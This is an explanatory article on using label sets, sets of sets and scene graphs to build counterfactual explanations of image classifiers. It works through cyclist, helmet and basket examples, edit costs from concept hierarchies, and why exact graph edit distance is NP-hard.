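# Scene graphs and label sets as explanations of what vision models decide

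## Label sets, scene graphs and explanations of a decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "driveway" or "runway". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the class from the pixels using millions of learned numbers. A person can learn very little from reading those numbers about why an image was put in one class rather than another. Researchers therefore often explain a decision by describing the image in everyday words and looking for the part of the description that the class depends on.

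How much such an explanation can contain depends on the form of the description. The simplest form is a label set, which lists what is in the picture. A scene graph is a network of objects that also records how many there are, which property belongs to which object and how the objects relate to each other. This extra detail takes work to produce, so it is useful to know when it changes the explanation.

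### Three pairs of scenes

A concept is a property or kind of thing that a person can name, such as "red" or "helmet". A label set is the unordered set of concepts present in an image, without counts or links between them. A list with counts adds the number of instances of each concept. A list of objects with attributes has one entry per object, which gives the object's kind and its properties, called attributes. A scene graph keeps that list and adds relations between pairs of objects.

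A photograph of one dog and a photograph of three dogs have the same label set, {dog}. The label set omits multiplicity, the number of instances of the same concept in an image, which a list with counts restores.

In the second pair, one picture shows a red car beside a white van, and the other shows a white car beside a red van. Both pictures contain the concepts car, van, red and white once each, so counting them cannot distinguish the pictures. The lost information is the binding, the assignment of an attribute or a role to the right object. A list of objects with attributes distinguishes the two pictures because it contains (car: red) and (van: white) for the first, and (car: white) and (van: red) for the second.

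The third pair shows a dog chasing a child and a child chasing a dog. Each picture has one dog and one child, and neither needs an attribute. Adding "chasing" to both label sets would leave them identical. Adding it only to the dog's entry would separate the pictures (the "sets of sets" representation does something similar), but that entry would then encode a relation. A scene graph records the relation as a (subject, relation, object) triple, which is (dog, chasing, child) for the first picture and (child, chasing, dog) for the second.

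| Pair of scenes | Label set | List with counts | Objects with their own attributes | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog; three dogs | same | different | different | different |
| Red car beside white van; white car beside red van | same | same | different | different |
| Dog chasing child; child chasing dog | same | same | same | different |

Each of these descriptions is the one to its right with something deleted: first the relations, then the grouping by object, then the counts. So two images with the same scene graph always have the same label set, but images with the same label set often have different scene graphs. The pairs are artificial in that everything else in them is equal. Two real photographs of dogs and children will usually differ in some other object, such as a fence or a ball, and then their label sets differ too.

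### Definition and origin of the scene graph

Johnson, Krishna and colleagues (2015), in *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs*, brought the scene graph into computer vision as a way to search for pictures. A popular search engine had returned poor results for the query "man holding fish and wearing hat on white boat", and they put this down to systems that ignore the structure of a query. Their definition starts from three vocabularies: a set C of object classes, a set A of attribute types and a set R of relationship types. A scene graph is then

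G = (O, E), with O = {o₁, …, oₙ} and E ⊆ O × R × O.

Each object oᵢ is a pair (cᵢ, Aᵢ) of one class from C and any number of attributes from A. O × R × O is the set of all possible triples of an object, a relation and an object, and E contains the triples that hold in the scene. The order inside a triple matters, so every edge has a direction. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition eleven years later. Some researchers draw attributes and relations as separate nodes, as in *Scene Graph Parsing as Dependency Parsing* (2018), but the graph contains the same facts.

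Read strictly, the definition treats three brown dogs as one object, because an object is only the pair of its class and its attributes, and a set contains each member once. Johnson and colleagues avoid this in practice by speaking of object instances and matching each instance to a region of the image, which they call grounding. A program that compares scene graphs likewise has to give every node its own identity, or it will merge the three dogs.

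Computer graphics has an older data structure that is also called a scene graph. In Khronos' *gltfTutorial 004 ScenesNodes*, a guide to a file format for three-dimensional models, a scene graph is a hierarchy of nodes in which each node can have a position, a rotation and a scale that also apply to all its children. If a wheel is a child of a car, moving the car moves the wheel. The edges pass on these geometrical transformations and do not represent relationships such as "chasing" or "wearing". The two uses share some history, since Johnson and colleagues drew on graphics work that used graphs to compare and generate three-dimensional scenes. From here on, "scene graph" has the computer-vision meaning.

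The 2015 retrieval experiment was an early measurement of what each layer of the description adds. Johnson and colleagues had crowd workers write scene graphs for 5,000 photographs, and kept 1,000 of the photographs for testing. For a given query graph, their program tried to assign every object o in the graph to a box γₒ in the image, and scored an assignment by the product

∏ P(o | γₒ) × ∏ P(γₒ, γₒ′ | o, r, o′).

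The first product runs over the objects and measures how well each box matches its object's class and attributes. The second runs over the edges and measures how well two boxes fit the relation r between their objects, using only the boxes' relative position and size. The program could therefore recognise "chasing" only as a typical arrangement of two rectangles. The image's score was the score of its best assignment.

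The query for each of 150 test photographs was its full graph, and the measure was how high the program ranked that photograph among the 1,000. The median rank was 28 with objects alone, and improved to 17.5 with attributes and to 14 with relations. The benefit of relations is less clear on other measures. Adding them lowered the share of queries with the right image among the first five results from 34.0% to 30.7%, and raised the share with the right image in first place only from 12.7% to 13.3%, a difference of one query out of 150.

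Relations made a clearer difference when Johnson and colleagues tried 119 small graphs, each with two objects, one relation and one or two attributes, such as "sitting man on bench". A correct image came first for 4.2% of these queries without relations and 10.9% with them, or about 5 queries against 13. For the bench query, the top result without relations showed a man and a bench, but the man was not sitting on it. Relations probably made less difference for the full graphs because those had about fourteen objects on average, and few other photographs share so many, so the list of objects nearly identifies the picture by itself. Relations help more when the rest of the description fits several pictures.

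*Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) then provided scene graphs on a much larger scale and became a standard source of them. Crowd workers wrote short phrases describing an average of 50 regions in each of its 108,077 images. Krishna and colleagues extracted objects, attributes and directed relations from the phrases and merged them into one graph per image. They also linked each word to an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that a program can treat "man" and "person" as related. Their example of why relations matter is almost the same as the third pair above, with a man in place of the child.

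The average image in *Visual Genome* has 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relations. With fewer attributes than objects, many objects have none, and a van without the attribute "white" may still be white. *Scene Graph Generation* (2022), a survey, adds that annotators sometimes give different relations for the same pair of objects. A scene graph therefore records only part of a scene, and two graphs can differ because different people wrote them.

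Researchers have since used scene graphs for many other tasks. In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) list answering questions about images, writing and scoring captions, and planning robot actions. Giberna and colleagues describe three-dimensional versions for robots, in which objects belong to rooms and rooms to buildings. *SimGraph* (2026) uses scene graphs to generate and edit images. In many of these applications a model produces the graph from an image or a text, which adds the model's mistakes to the gaps that human annotators leave. The first two pairs of scenes also correspond to known weaknesses of current systems. Xiao and colleagues include incorrect attribute binding and incorrect instance counts among the typical errors of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

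### Explaining a decision with concepts

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to an input that would give it a different predicted class. For a loan application, it might be a slightly higher income. For an image, the smallest change to the pixels is usually useless as an explanation, because a tiny, invisible change can flip the class in many classifiers. Researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example. Concept-based methods express the change in concepts, for example "with a second dog in it, this picture would be in the other class". *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) cites a formal argument by Browne and Swift that this semantic content is what distinguishes a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example.

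One way to find such a change is to search existing images. Dimitriou and colleagues start with an image in class A and an explanation dataset, which is a collection of images with semantic descriptions. They look for the image in another class with the smallest graph edit distance, the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn the first image's scene graph into the other's. The retrieved image and the list of edits together form the explanation. The change is the smallest only among images in the collection, and its size depends on how each edit is weighted. This Athens group has produced most of the direct comparisons between sets and graphs as explanations.

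A search of this kind needs only the class that the classifier assigns to each image. It is therefore a black-box method, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Dimitriou and colleagues give a practical reason for using such methods: many of the strongest models are proprietary, and their users cannot inspect them.

A second approach generates new images. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses them to answer questions of the form "would the model classify the person as young if …?", where the blank is a change to a named concept. The method generates images with that change and uses the classifier's outputs to estimate the probability that the class would change too. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the method distinguishes the concept "young", which describes the person in the picture, from the class "young", which is the classifier's output.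 Explanations based on label sets and scene graphs need the same distinction, because an annotation describes the scene, which is only indirect evidence of what happened in the model.

White-box methods have access to the inside of a model, so they can change something there and observe the effect on the decision, which is not possible by comparing the annotations of two photographs. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes two trials with a photograph that a network correctly classified as a driveway, with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from the network's internal representation of parts of the image did not change the class in either trial. Then adding another concept changed it to "runway" with 57% confidence in one trial and to an outdoor apartment building with 22% in the other. The second result is weak, because 78% of the confidence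 lay with other classes.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what the model's decision depended on. An explanation can be true of the images and still be unfaithful. Suppose a classifier puts an image of a red car and a white van in one class and an image of a white car and a red van in another, and a search of scene graphs returns "swap the two colours" as the explanation. This edit correctly describes a difference between the two images. But if one image was also darker, the classifier may have responded to the brightness instead, and the explanation would be the same. How convincing an explanation looks therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* makes a similar point about explanation methods that people judge only by eye, and cites earlier work showing that they can mislead.

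Interventions give better evidence, provided they include a control. *CAGE-SGG* (2026) has a clear design for this, although it concerns scene graph generators, not image classifiers. The method takes a relation that a model has predicted between two objects and alters the scene in two ways. The first removes evidence that the relation needs, for example by masking an object or erasing the region where the two meet. The second changes irrelevant features and leaves that evidence in place. A relation gets a high score only if it is plausible in the original scene, becomes weaker under the first change and stays stable under the second. Without the second change, a drop in the score might only mean that any change to the image lowers it. The same design would suit a classifier, with the predicted class in place of the predicted relation.

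### When a representation loses decisive information

The cases that follow call for a common test of whether a description leaves out too much. The wording of this one is this reference's own and does not come from a published source:

> A representation loses decisive information for a classifier when two images have the same representation but receive different classes.

Let r(x) be the representation of an image x and f(x) its predicted class. The representation loses decisive information if there are images x and y with r(x) = r(y) and f(x) ≠ f(y). No rule that uses only the representation can then reproduce the classifier's decisions, since it would have to give two different outputs for the same input. A counterfactual explanation lists the changes that lead from one image to another in a different class. For x and y, this list is empty because their representations are identical,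 even though their classes differ.

Whether a representation loses decisive information also depends on the classifier. A classifier that detects dogs puts both pictures in the third pair in the same class, so the label set loses nothing that matters there. A classifier that detects children in danger should separate the two pictures. If it does, the label set, the list with counts and the list of objects with attributes all lose decisive information, but the scene graph keeps it for this pair.

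A representation that fails the test is missing something that affects the decision, but the test does not identify what. Two photographs with the same label set may differ in a relation, but also in brightness, camera angle or an object that the annotators skipped. Attributing the change of class to the relation requires images that differ in little besides that relation, which are easy to produce as drawn scenes but hard to obtain as photographs.

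Passing the test is even less informative when the representation is detailed. An average graph has 35 objects and 21 relations, so two photographs will hardly ever have identical graphs, and a representation that never repeats cannot fail the test. A unique file name for every image would also pass, but it would explain nothing about the decision. Showing that a classifier used a relation in the graph requires changing that relation in the image and observing whether the class changes.

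## Cyclists and helmets: what is lost when a scene becomes a set

Dimitriou and colleagues introduce their graph method with two comparisons of street photographs. One compares two candidate counterfactuals for the same source image. Both candidates show men riding bikes, but one has many more riders. An earlier method from the same group describes images by sets, and it rates the two candidates as equally close to the source because repeated riders add nothing to a set. Dimitriou and colleagues write that it would treat a single rider like tens of cyclists. A user could then receive a crowd scene as the "smallest" change when a much closer image was available.

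In the other comparison, the source image contains a man on a bike and a helmet that he is not wearing, and the counterfactual image shows a rider wearing the helmet. Both images have the same set of concepts, so comparing the sets yields no edits. Comparing the graphs yields one edit, a new "wearing" relation between the man and the helmet. Dimitriou and colleagues argue that this edit is the crucial part of the explanation for a classifier that separates safe from unsafe driving.

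Both comparisons only illustrate what each kind of description can express. None of the paper's experiments uses a classifier for safe and unsafe driving, and the photograph of the unsafe rider comes from a newspaper, so the comparisons are not evidence that a model has ever relied on a rider count or a worn helmet.

The same applies to a third example, from *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024), which compares several techniques for finding the nearest graph. A person in front of a parked car counts as safe, and a person in front of moving cars on a motorway counts as unsafe. According to the caption, the difference lies in the relationship between the person, the car and the road. But a plain label set may already separate the two pictures, because the caption uses "parked" only for the first, and "moving" and "motorway" only for the second.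 A fairer test would put a person, a parked car, a moving car and a motorway in both pictures, and change only which car the person is standing in front of.

Whether a set-based method would miss a difference of this kind depends on how much of the graph it keeps. The Athens group has published two such methods, which keep different amounts.

### Edits to a plain set of concepts

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes each image by a plain label set. An edit can replace, delete or insert a concept, and its weight depends on how far apart the concepts are in a hierarchy such as WordNet. The distance between two images is the lowest total weight of edits that turn one label set into the other.

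To compute it, the program removes the concepts that the two sets share and compares each remaining concept in one set with each in the other. It then pairs concepts across the sets so that the total difference between paired concepts is as small as possible and no concept appears in two pairs. Mathematicians call this a minimum-weight bipartite matching ("bipartite" because every pair has one member from each set).

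Filandrianos and colleagues work through the change from {Cat, Insect} to {Animal}. Replacing Cat with Animal costs 2, and deleting Insect costs another 2. Alternatively, replacing Insect with Animal costs 1, and deleting Cat costs 3. Both options total 4, so the distance is 4. Their pseudocode only pairs concepts with other concepts, so it needs a small addition to produce these deletions. Adding blank entries to both sets would be enough, because pairing a concept with a blank would then mean deleting or inserting it.

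The classifier comes in when the program chooses an explanation. For two images a and b with concept sets C_a and C_b, Filandrianos and colleagues define the significance of going from a to b as

σ(a, b) = |F(a) − F(b)| / D(C_a, C_b),

where F is the classifier's output and D is the distance between the sets. A step is significant if a small change in concepts comes with a large change in the output. The program gives each step a length of 1/σ and finds the shortest route from the starting image to any image in the target class. The route may pass through other images on the way. The group's later methods drop the intermediate steps and retrieve the nearest image in the target class directly.

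Plain sets, without counts or relations, can produce useful explanations. Filandrianos and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that recognises types of places, using photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For one bedroom, the only edit needed to reach the class "playhouse" was to add a child. For another, adding a cat led to "veterinarian's office". The retrieved images also showed bedrooms, so the classifier had mislabelled them, and each edit suggests a plausible reason.

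Filandrianos and colleagues also combined the explanations for many images. A concept's importance is the number of times the edits insert it minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of starting images. For the target class "computer room", the edits often inserted people but never laptops or computers, which looked like a bug. When the researchers checked, they found that most of the images in that class contained no computers and showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories. They concluded that people affected the classifier's decisions more than laptops did. That is possible, but the classifier may also have responded to the look of the rooms, which no edit could have included because COCO's labels name only objects.

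The 2022 paper ends with plans to add relations and individual objects to the descriptions.

### Relations written as labels

In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) took up that plan and started from full graphs. Ideally, their program would retrieve the target-class image with the smallest graph edit distance.

Computing the exact distance between two graphs is NP-hard, which in practice means that the running time of every known algorithm can grow extremely fast as the graphs get larger. The program must also compare every pair of images, and a collection of only 500 images has 124,750 pairs. Dervakos and colleagues kept an exact graph search as an option but judged it infeasible for large collections. As an alternative, they turned each graph into sets, though they acknowledged that "converting a graph into a set without losing information is not generally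 possible".

Their conversion keeps more than a plain label set does. Each object gets its own set of labels, which contains its concepts and one extra label for each outgoing relation. The extra label names the relation and the kind of object at the other end. Their example is a cat eating a fish in water, with the triples (cat, eating, fish) and (fish, in, water). It becomes

{Cat, eats Fish}, {Fish, in Water}, {Water}.

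Description logic is a family of formal languages for stating facts about concepts. In its notation, the label "eats Fish" is ∃eating.Fish, which means "is eating at least one fish". The label does not specify which fish. This causes no problem in this picture because there is only one. If there were a second fish on a plate, the sets would still contain "eats Fish", but nothing would connect the label to the fish in the water.

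Comparing two such descriptions takes two rounds of matching, one inside the other. Suppose the second picture shows a cat eating a fish on a plate, which gives {Cat, eats Fish}, {Fish, on Plate}, {Plate}. The inner round compares individual objects. It takes one object from each picture and finds the cheapest way to turn the labels of the one into the labels of the other, just as the 2022 method does for whole images. With three objects in each picture, there are nine such comparisons. If every edit costs 1, to keep the numbers simple, the results are:

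| | {Cat, eats Fish} | {Fish, on Plate} | {Plate} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Cat, eats Fish} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {Fish, in Water} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {Water} | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The outer round uses this table to pair each object in the first picture with one in the second so that the sum of the pairs' entries is as low as possible. Here it pairs cat with cat, fish with fish and water with plate, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The explanation consists of the inner round's edits for these pairs, which replace "in Water" with "on Plate" and Water with Plate.

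The method is fast because the program can fill in the whole table of costs before it pairs any objects. With ten objects in each picture there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, but a matching algorithm doesn't have to try them all, because the cost of each pair is fixed and the costs simply add up. Matching graphs is harder because the cost of one pair can depend on which others are chosen. If the program pairs a rider in one picture with a rider in the other, it can keep the "riding" relation only if it also pairs their bikes. Dervakos and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the connection to a particular bike with the words "riding Bike", which also deletes the information about which bike it is.

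Turning a graph into sets can also change the number of edits. If the cat were eating a bird in the water instead of a fish, the graph would need one substitution, Fish to Bird. The sets would need two, because "Fish" also appears in the cat's label "eats Fish". Changing an object with five incoming relations can therefore count as six edits.

Dervakos and colleagues also note that, whichever description they use, they cannot check whether a scene with the proposed edits would get the new class, because they have no way to make those edits in the photograph. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues later used an image-editing model to make such edits in *V-CECE*.

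### One rider and ten riders

Two pictures make the rider example from the 2024 figure exact. One shows a man riding a bike, and the other shows ten men, each riding his own bike. Neither picture contains anything else.

The graph of the first picture has two nodes, man and bike, and one edge, "riding". The second picture has ten riders, so its graph has 20 nodes and 10 edges. The shortest edit path from the first graph to the second has 27 insertions, 18 of nodes and 9 of edges, because each edit adds at most one node or one edge.

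A picture of one rider is converted to two sets, {Man, riding Bike} and {Bike}. A picture of ten riders produces ten copies of each, but the copies merge, leaving the same two sets. The distance between the pictures is therefore 0, and the list of edits is empty. If a classifier labelled the first picture "lone cyclist" and the second "bicycle race", the sets of sets would lose decisive information in the sense defined earlier. Dimitriou and colleagues are right about this, at least for the 2023 method as defined.

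But the program could solve this problem without graphs, simply by keeping one entry for each object, even when several entries are identical. The description of the ten riders would then have 20 entries, and the outer round would have to insert 18 of them: nine copies of {Man, riding Bike}, with two labels each, and nine copies of {Bike}, with one. That makes 9 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 27 inserted labels, the same number as for the graphs, because each node and each edge contributes one label here.

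The group's programs may already have done something like this. One explanation in the 2022 paper leads from a bedroom to a computer room in two steps. According to Filandrianos and colleagues, the first step adds a person, and the second adds two more people and two more laptops to a scene that already had both. Their definition rules out the second step, since an edit can insert a concept only if the set does not yet contain it. Either the program kept duplicates, or the researchers themselves counted the people and laptops in the photographs. In both cases, the rider example supports counting objects, which a method can do without recording any relations between them.

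### A helmet worn and a helmet hanging on the bike

In the next pair, a man rides a bike in both pictures. In one he is wearing a helmet, and in the other the helmet hangs on the bike. The triples are

- worn: (man, riding, bike), (man, wearing, helmet);
- hanging: (man, riding, bike), (helmet, on, bike).

Both label sets are {man, bike, helmet}, and counting the objects doesn't distinguish them because each occurs once. The helmet example in the 2024 figure is therefore correct for a plain set. A method that compares these label sets would find nothing to change.

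The 2023 encoding gives a different result:

- worn: {Man, riding Bike, wearing Helmet}, {Bike}, {Helmet};
- hanging: {Man, riding Bike}, {Bike}, {Helmet, on Bike}.

The program turns the hanging helmet into the worn one by inserting "wearing Helmet" into the man's set and deleting "on Bike" from the helmet's. Each edit counts as 1, so the distance is 2. The graphs also differ by two edits, a deleted edge and an inserted one. In this case the sets of sets give the same explanation as the scene graph, including the edit that Dimitriou and colleagues consider crucial.

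This matters because they present the figure as a comparison between their graphs and the sets of sets of Dervakos and colleagues. For the helmet, the criticism does not apply to sets of sets. Dervakos and colleagues had reported the distinction a year earlier, in an experiment with pedestrians and drivers where "wearing helmet" and "helmet" appear as separate additions. "Helmet" alone was added less often, and they suggest that those additions came from photographs in which the helmet was on the handlebars.

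The mismatch probably arises because, as Dimitriou and colleagues write in their 2024 paper, the 2023 method of Dervakos and colleagues uses relations only in the experiments that correspond to the one with pedestrians and drivers. In the tests on bird photographs and on scenes from *Visual Genome*, it used concepts alone. The 2024 paper therefore uses one name for two quite different baselines, and the helmet example fits the weaker one, which lacks relations. When a graph performs better than this baseline, the advantage could come from relations that sets of sets would have kept too. Testing whether the graph itself adds anything would require comparing it, on the same images, with sets of sets that include relations and counts.

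### Two riders, one helmet and one basket

Some facts do need the graph. Take two men on two bikes, with one helmet and one basket between them. One of the men is wearing the helmet. In picture A the basket is on his bike, and in picture B it is on the other man's. With numbers to tell the objects apart, the triples are

| Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|
| (man 1, wearing, helmet) | (man 1, wearing, helmet) |
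| (man 1, riding, bike 1) | (man 1, riding, bike 1) |
| (man 2, riding, bike 2) | (man 2, riding, bike 2) |
| (bike 1, has, basket) | (bike 2, has, basket) |

The conversion to sets of sets drops the numbers. Both pictures become

{Man, wearing Helmet, riding Bike}, {Man, riding Bike}, {Bike, has Basket}, {Bike}, {Helmet}, {Basket}.

All six sets are different, so no copies merge and counting them would add nothing. The outer round pairs each set with an identical set in the other picture, so the distance is 0. Turning one graph into the other takes two edits, deleting the "has" edge at one bike and inserting it at the other. One edit cannot be enough, because the two graphs have the same numbers of nodes and edges, with the same labels. An insertion or deletion would change those numbers, and a substitution would change the labels.

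Suppose a delivery company requires anyone who carries goods to wear a helmet, and trains a classifier to flag violations. Picture A shows a rider who follows the rule, while the man with the basket in picture B has no helmet. A working classifier puts the pictures in different classes, but an explanation based on sets of sets can't account for the difference.

The sets lose the fact that the man with the helmet is riding the bike with the basket. That fact combines two relations, "riding" and "has", that involve the same bike. Each set covers only one object and the relations that start from it, so the man's set includes "riding Bike" but nothing more about that bike, and the bike's set doesn't record who is riding it.

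Dimitriou and colleagues give their own example with this structure, in an appendix rather than in their opening figure. A person is on a motorbike in a store, and another motorbike is outside on the road. From the graph, a reader can guess that the store is a dealership and that the person is trying out a motorbike without driving it. The sets of sets contain {Person, riding Motorbike}, {Motorbike, in Store} and {Motorbike, on Road}, which don't show which motorbike the person is on. This is a better argument for graphs than the helmet example because it holds even when the set-based method uses relations. Like the opening figure, it is a thought experiment, and no change in a classifier's decision was measured.

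The person on the motorway is a similar case if both pictures contain the same objects, but whether the person's set keeps the difference between them depends on how the annotators describe the cars. If "parked" and "moving" are properties of the cars, the difference is kept. Dervakos and colleagues add a label for every concept that applies to the object at the other end of a relation, so the person's set would contain "in front of something parked" or "in front of something moving". If the annotators instead record (car, on, motorway) for one car and (car, in, parking space) for the other, the difference disappears from the person's set, which contains only "in front of Car" in both pictures.

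Extending the labels by another step would separate the two basket pictures, because the first man's set in picture A would then contain "riding a bike that has a basket". A fact that spans three relations would need yet another step, and each step would make the labels longer and more numerous. Even labels of unlimited length would not be enough for some scenes. Suppose six people each have a hand on the shoulder of the person ahead, either in one circle of six or in two circles of three. Both pictures have six identical descriptions, "a person with a hand on a person with a hand on a person …", however far they continue, so the labels cannot show whether there is one circle or two, but the graph can.

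Ordinary annotations can produce the same kind of loss. Suppose a man and a child are cycling and only one of them is wearing a helmet. If the annotators write (man, wearing, helmet) or (child, wearing, helmet), the sets of sets show which one. But a helmet can also appear as (helmet, on, head), a triple that Dimitriou and colleagues obtained from an automatic scene graph generator. With (man, has, head) and (child, has, head), the sets become {Man, has Head}, {Child, has Head}, {Helmet, on Head} and two copies of {Head}. These sets are the same whether the helmet is on the man's head or the child's.

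## Two street scenes compared by edit distance and by shared facts

The edits in the helmet and basket examples were easy to find by eye because the pictures contain only a few objects. A program searching a large collection has to find such edits for thousands of pairs of graphs, and for each pair it must match the objects in one picture to those in the other.

### Matching the helmet scenes

A man is riding a bike in both helmet scenes. The scene with the worn helmet also has the triple (man, wearing, helmet), and the one with the hanging helmet has (helmet, on, bike).

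An edit path is a sequence of edits that turns one graph into another. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one node or one edge, and a substitution changes only the label. A node can disappear only after its edges have gone, and a new edge needs two existing nodes. Bougleux, Brun and colleagues (2015), in *A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance*, give every edit e a cost c(e) and define the graph edit distance as the total cost of the cheapest path:

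d(G₁, G₂) = min [c(e₁) + c(e₂) + … + c(eₖ)],

where the minimum runs over all edit paths e₁, …, eₖ from G₁ to G₂.

The number of edit paths is infinite, since a program could insert a hat and delete it again any number of times. Bougleux and colleagues exclude such paths, then prove that, apart from the order of the edits, each remaining path corresponds to exactly one matching of the nodes. In a matching, each object has one partner in the other graph or none. The path deletes objects without partners from the first graph and inserts the objects without partners from the second.

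The matching also determines what happens to the edges. If an edge joins two objects in the first graph and another joins their partners in the second in the same direction, the path keeps the edge, changing its label if necessary. If only the objects in the first graph are joined, the path deletes the edge, and if only their partners are joined, the path inserts one.

Two graphs with three nodes each have 34 possible matchings, including those that leave objects without a partner. Three of them, with every edit costing 1, are:

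| Matching | Edits from worn to hanging | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| man–man, bike–bike, helmet–helmet | delete "wearing", insert "on" | 2 |
| man–man, bike–bike, no partner for the helmet | delete "wearing" and the helmet, insert another helmet and "on" | 4 |
| man–man, bike–helmet, helmet–bike | relabel both objects, delete "riding", relabel "wearing" as "riding", insert "on" | 5 |

The first matching is the cheapest of all 34, so the distance is 2.

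Suppose a classifier labels the first picture "safe" and the second "unsafe", and the second is the nearest "unsafe" picture in the collection. The edit path can then be read as an explanation that the first picture would be "unsafe" if the helmet were on the bike instead of on the man. But the classifier has only labelled two whole photographs, which doesn't show that moving the helmet would change the label.

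The path also doesn't show whether both edits matter. A photograph of the same man and bike, with a helmet that has no recorded relation to either, would be at distance 1. If the collection contained that photograph and the classifier labelled it "unsafe", the program would return it instead, and "on" would disappear from the explanation. Some edits may appear in an explanation only because the collection had no closer photograph.

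### What an edit should cost

With unit costs, replacing a cat with a dog is as large a change as replacing it with an ant. Dervakos and colleagues instead take their costs from a hierarchy of concepts. In their example, Cat and Dog are kinds of Mammal, Ant is a kind of Insect, and Mammal and Insect are kinds of Animal. The cost of a substitution is the number of steps on the shortest path between the two concepts, so it is 1 for Cat to Mammal, 2 for Cat to Dog and 4 for Cat to Ant.

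Inserting or deleting a concept adds its distance from the top node, which covers everything, to the edit distance. If Animal is directly below the top, inserting Animal adds 1 and inserting Cat adds 3, so specific concepts add more than general ones. The same rule applies to relations. A relation that the hierarchy does not arrange any further is directly below the top, so inserting or deleting it adds 1, and the edit distance between the helmet scenes remains 2.

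These costs can change which picture is nearest. Let the source picture show a cat and a box side by side on a table, and let the target class contain two candidates:

| Candidate | Edits | Number of edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ant and a box on the table | Cat to Ant | 1 | 4 |
| The cat in the box, the box on the table | delete (cat, on, table), insert (cat, in, box) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The first candidate needs fewer edits, so ranking by number of edits gives the explanation that the picture would need an ant in place of the cat. The second has the lower total edit weight, so ranking by weight gives the explanation that the cat would have to be in the box. The classifier's outputs are the same in both cases.

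Route lengths also depend on how finely the hierarchy is divided. Adding a level "Carnivore" between Mammal and both Cat and Dog would lengthen the route from Cat to Ant from 4 steps to 5, even though the animals and photographs stay the same. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps may not be the best way to measure similarity.

They also let users set edit costs by hand. In their example, a user with a collection of pictures of people might give the edit from Old to Young an infinite cost because nobody can carry it out. But an edit path could still delete Old and insert Young, so the user would have to block that combination too.

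The edit costs also determine whether relations affect the distance. *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (Limmer and Kriege, 2026) discusses a cost function that assigns zero to every edge edit. The distance then depends only on the objects, so the two helmet scenes are at distance 0, as they were when compared as plain label sets.

The designer of the hierarchy or the user chooses the edit costs, and therefore judges which scenes are similar. This judgement does not depend on the classifier, whose output may change a lot after a small step in WordNet and not at all after a large one. Repeating a search with different costs would at least show whether an explanation depends on them.

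### Two explanations at the same distance

Two different edit paths can also be equally cheap. In both basket scenes, two men ride two bikes and man 1 wears the only helmet. The basket is on his bike in picture A and on the other man's bike in picture B. The helmet and the basket each have an obvious partner, which leaves four ways of pairing the men and the bikes:

| Men | Bikes | Edits from A to B | Unit cost |
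|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1, 2–2 | 1–1, 2–2 | move the basket to the other bike | 2 |
| 1–2, 2–1 | 1–2, 2–1 | move the helmet to the other man | 2 |
| 1–1, 2–2 | 1–2, 2–1 | make the men swap bikes | 4 |
| 1–2, 2–1 | 1–1, 2–2 | move the basket and the helmet and make the men swap bikes | 8 |

Each "move" is a deletion and an insertion. The first two paths each take two edits and lead to a picture in which the man with the basket has no helmet, but one explanation is about where the basket is and the other is about who is wearing the helmet. The one a program prints can depend on the arbitrary order in which it lists the nodes.

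Moving an object causes another problem when researchers combine many explanations. The Athens group measures a concept's importance by subtracting the number of removals from the number of insertions, and Dervakos and colleagues apply this measure to relations too. Moving the helmet from one man to the other deletes one "wearing" edge and inserts another, so "wearing" scores 0. If a classifier's decisions depended on which man wears the helmet, the overall statistics would not reveal this, even if every individual explanation did.

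### Why exact distances take so long

If each picture has ten objects, there are 234,662,231 ways to match them, counting those that leave objects unmatched. A good algorithm can avoid trying them all by matching objects one at a time and abandoning a partial matching once its total edit cost is certain to exceed that of the best complete matching found so far. Even so, there is strong reason to think no algorithm is fast on all large graphs.

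The reason is that edit distance can answer a question already known to be hard, which is whether one graph occurs inside another. Take a graph with 3 nodes and 2 edges and a larger one with 35 nodes and 21 edges. Turning the small graph into the large one needs at least 32 new nodes and 19 new edges. With unit costs the distance is therefore exactly 51 if the large graph contains the small one, and more than 51 if it does not. Limmer and Kriege give the general formula, which they credit to Zeng and colleagues:

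d(G₁, G₂) = (|V₂| − |V₁|) + (|E₂| − |E₁|),

where |V| is the number of nodes and |E| the number of edges. A pattern with three nodes is easy to look for, but the search becomes hard when the pattern is large too. Finding such patterns is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for edit distance would give fast algorithms for this problem and for a large family of other problems that have resisted decades of work. This is what it means for edit distance to be NP-hard.

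Limmer and Kriege prove that computing the edit distance remains NP-hard even when both graphs are chains of nodes with labelled edges. Their proof starts from the puzzle of dividing 3m numbers into m groups of three that each sum to A. For each number, the first chain has a stretch of that many identical edges, with separators between the stretches. The second chain has m stretches of A + 2 edges each. If the puzzle has a solution, the three stretches for each group fit into one long stretch, and the 2 extra edges provide the gaps between them. If it has none, some edges are left over and the edit distance is larger.

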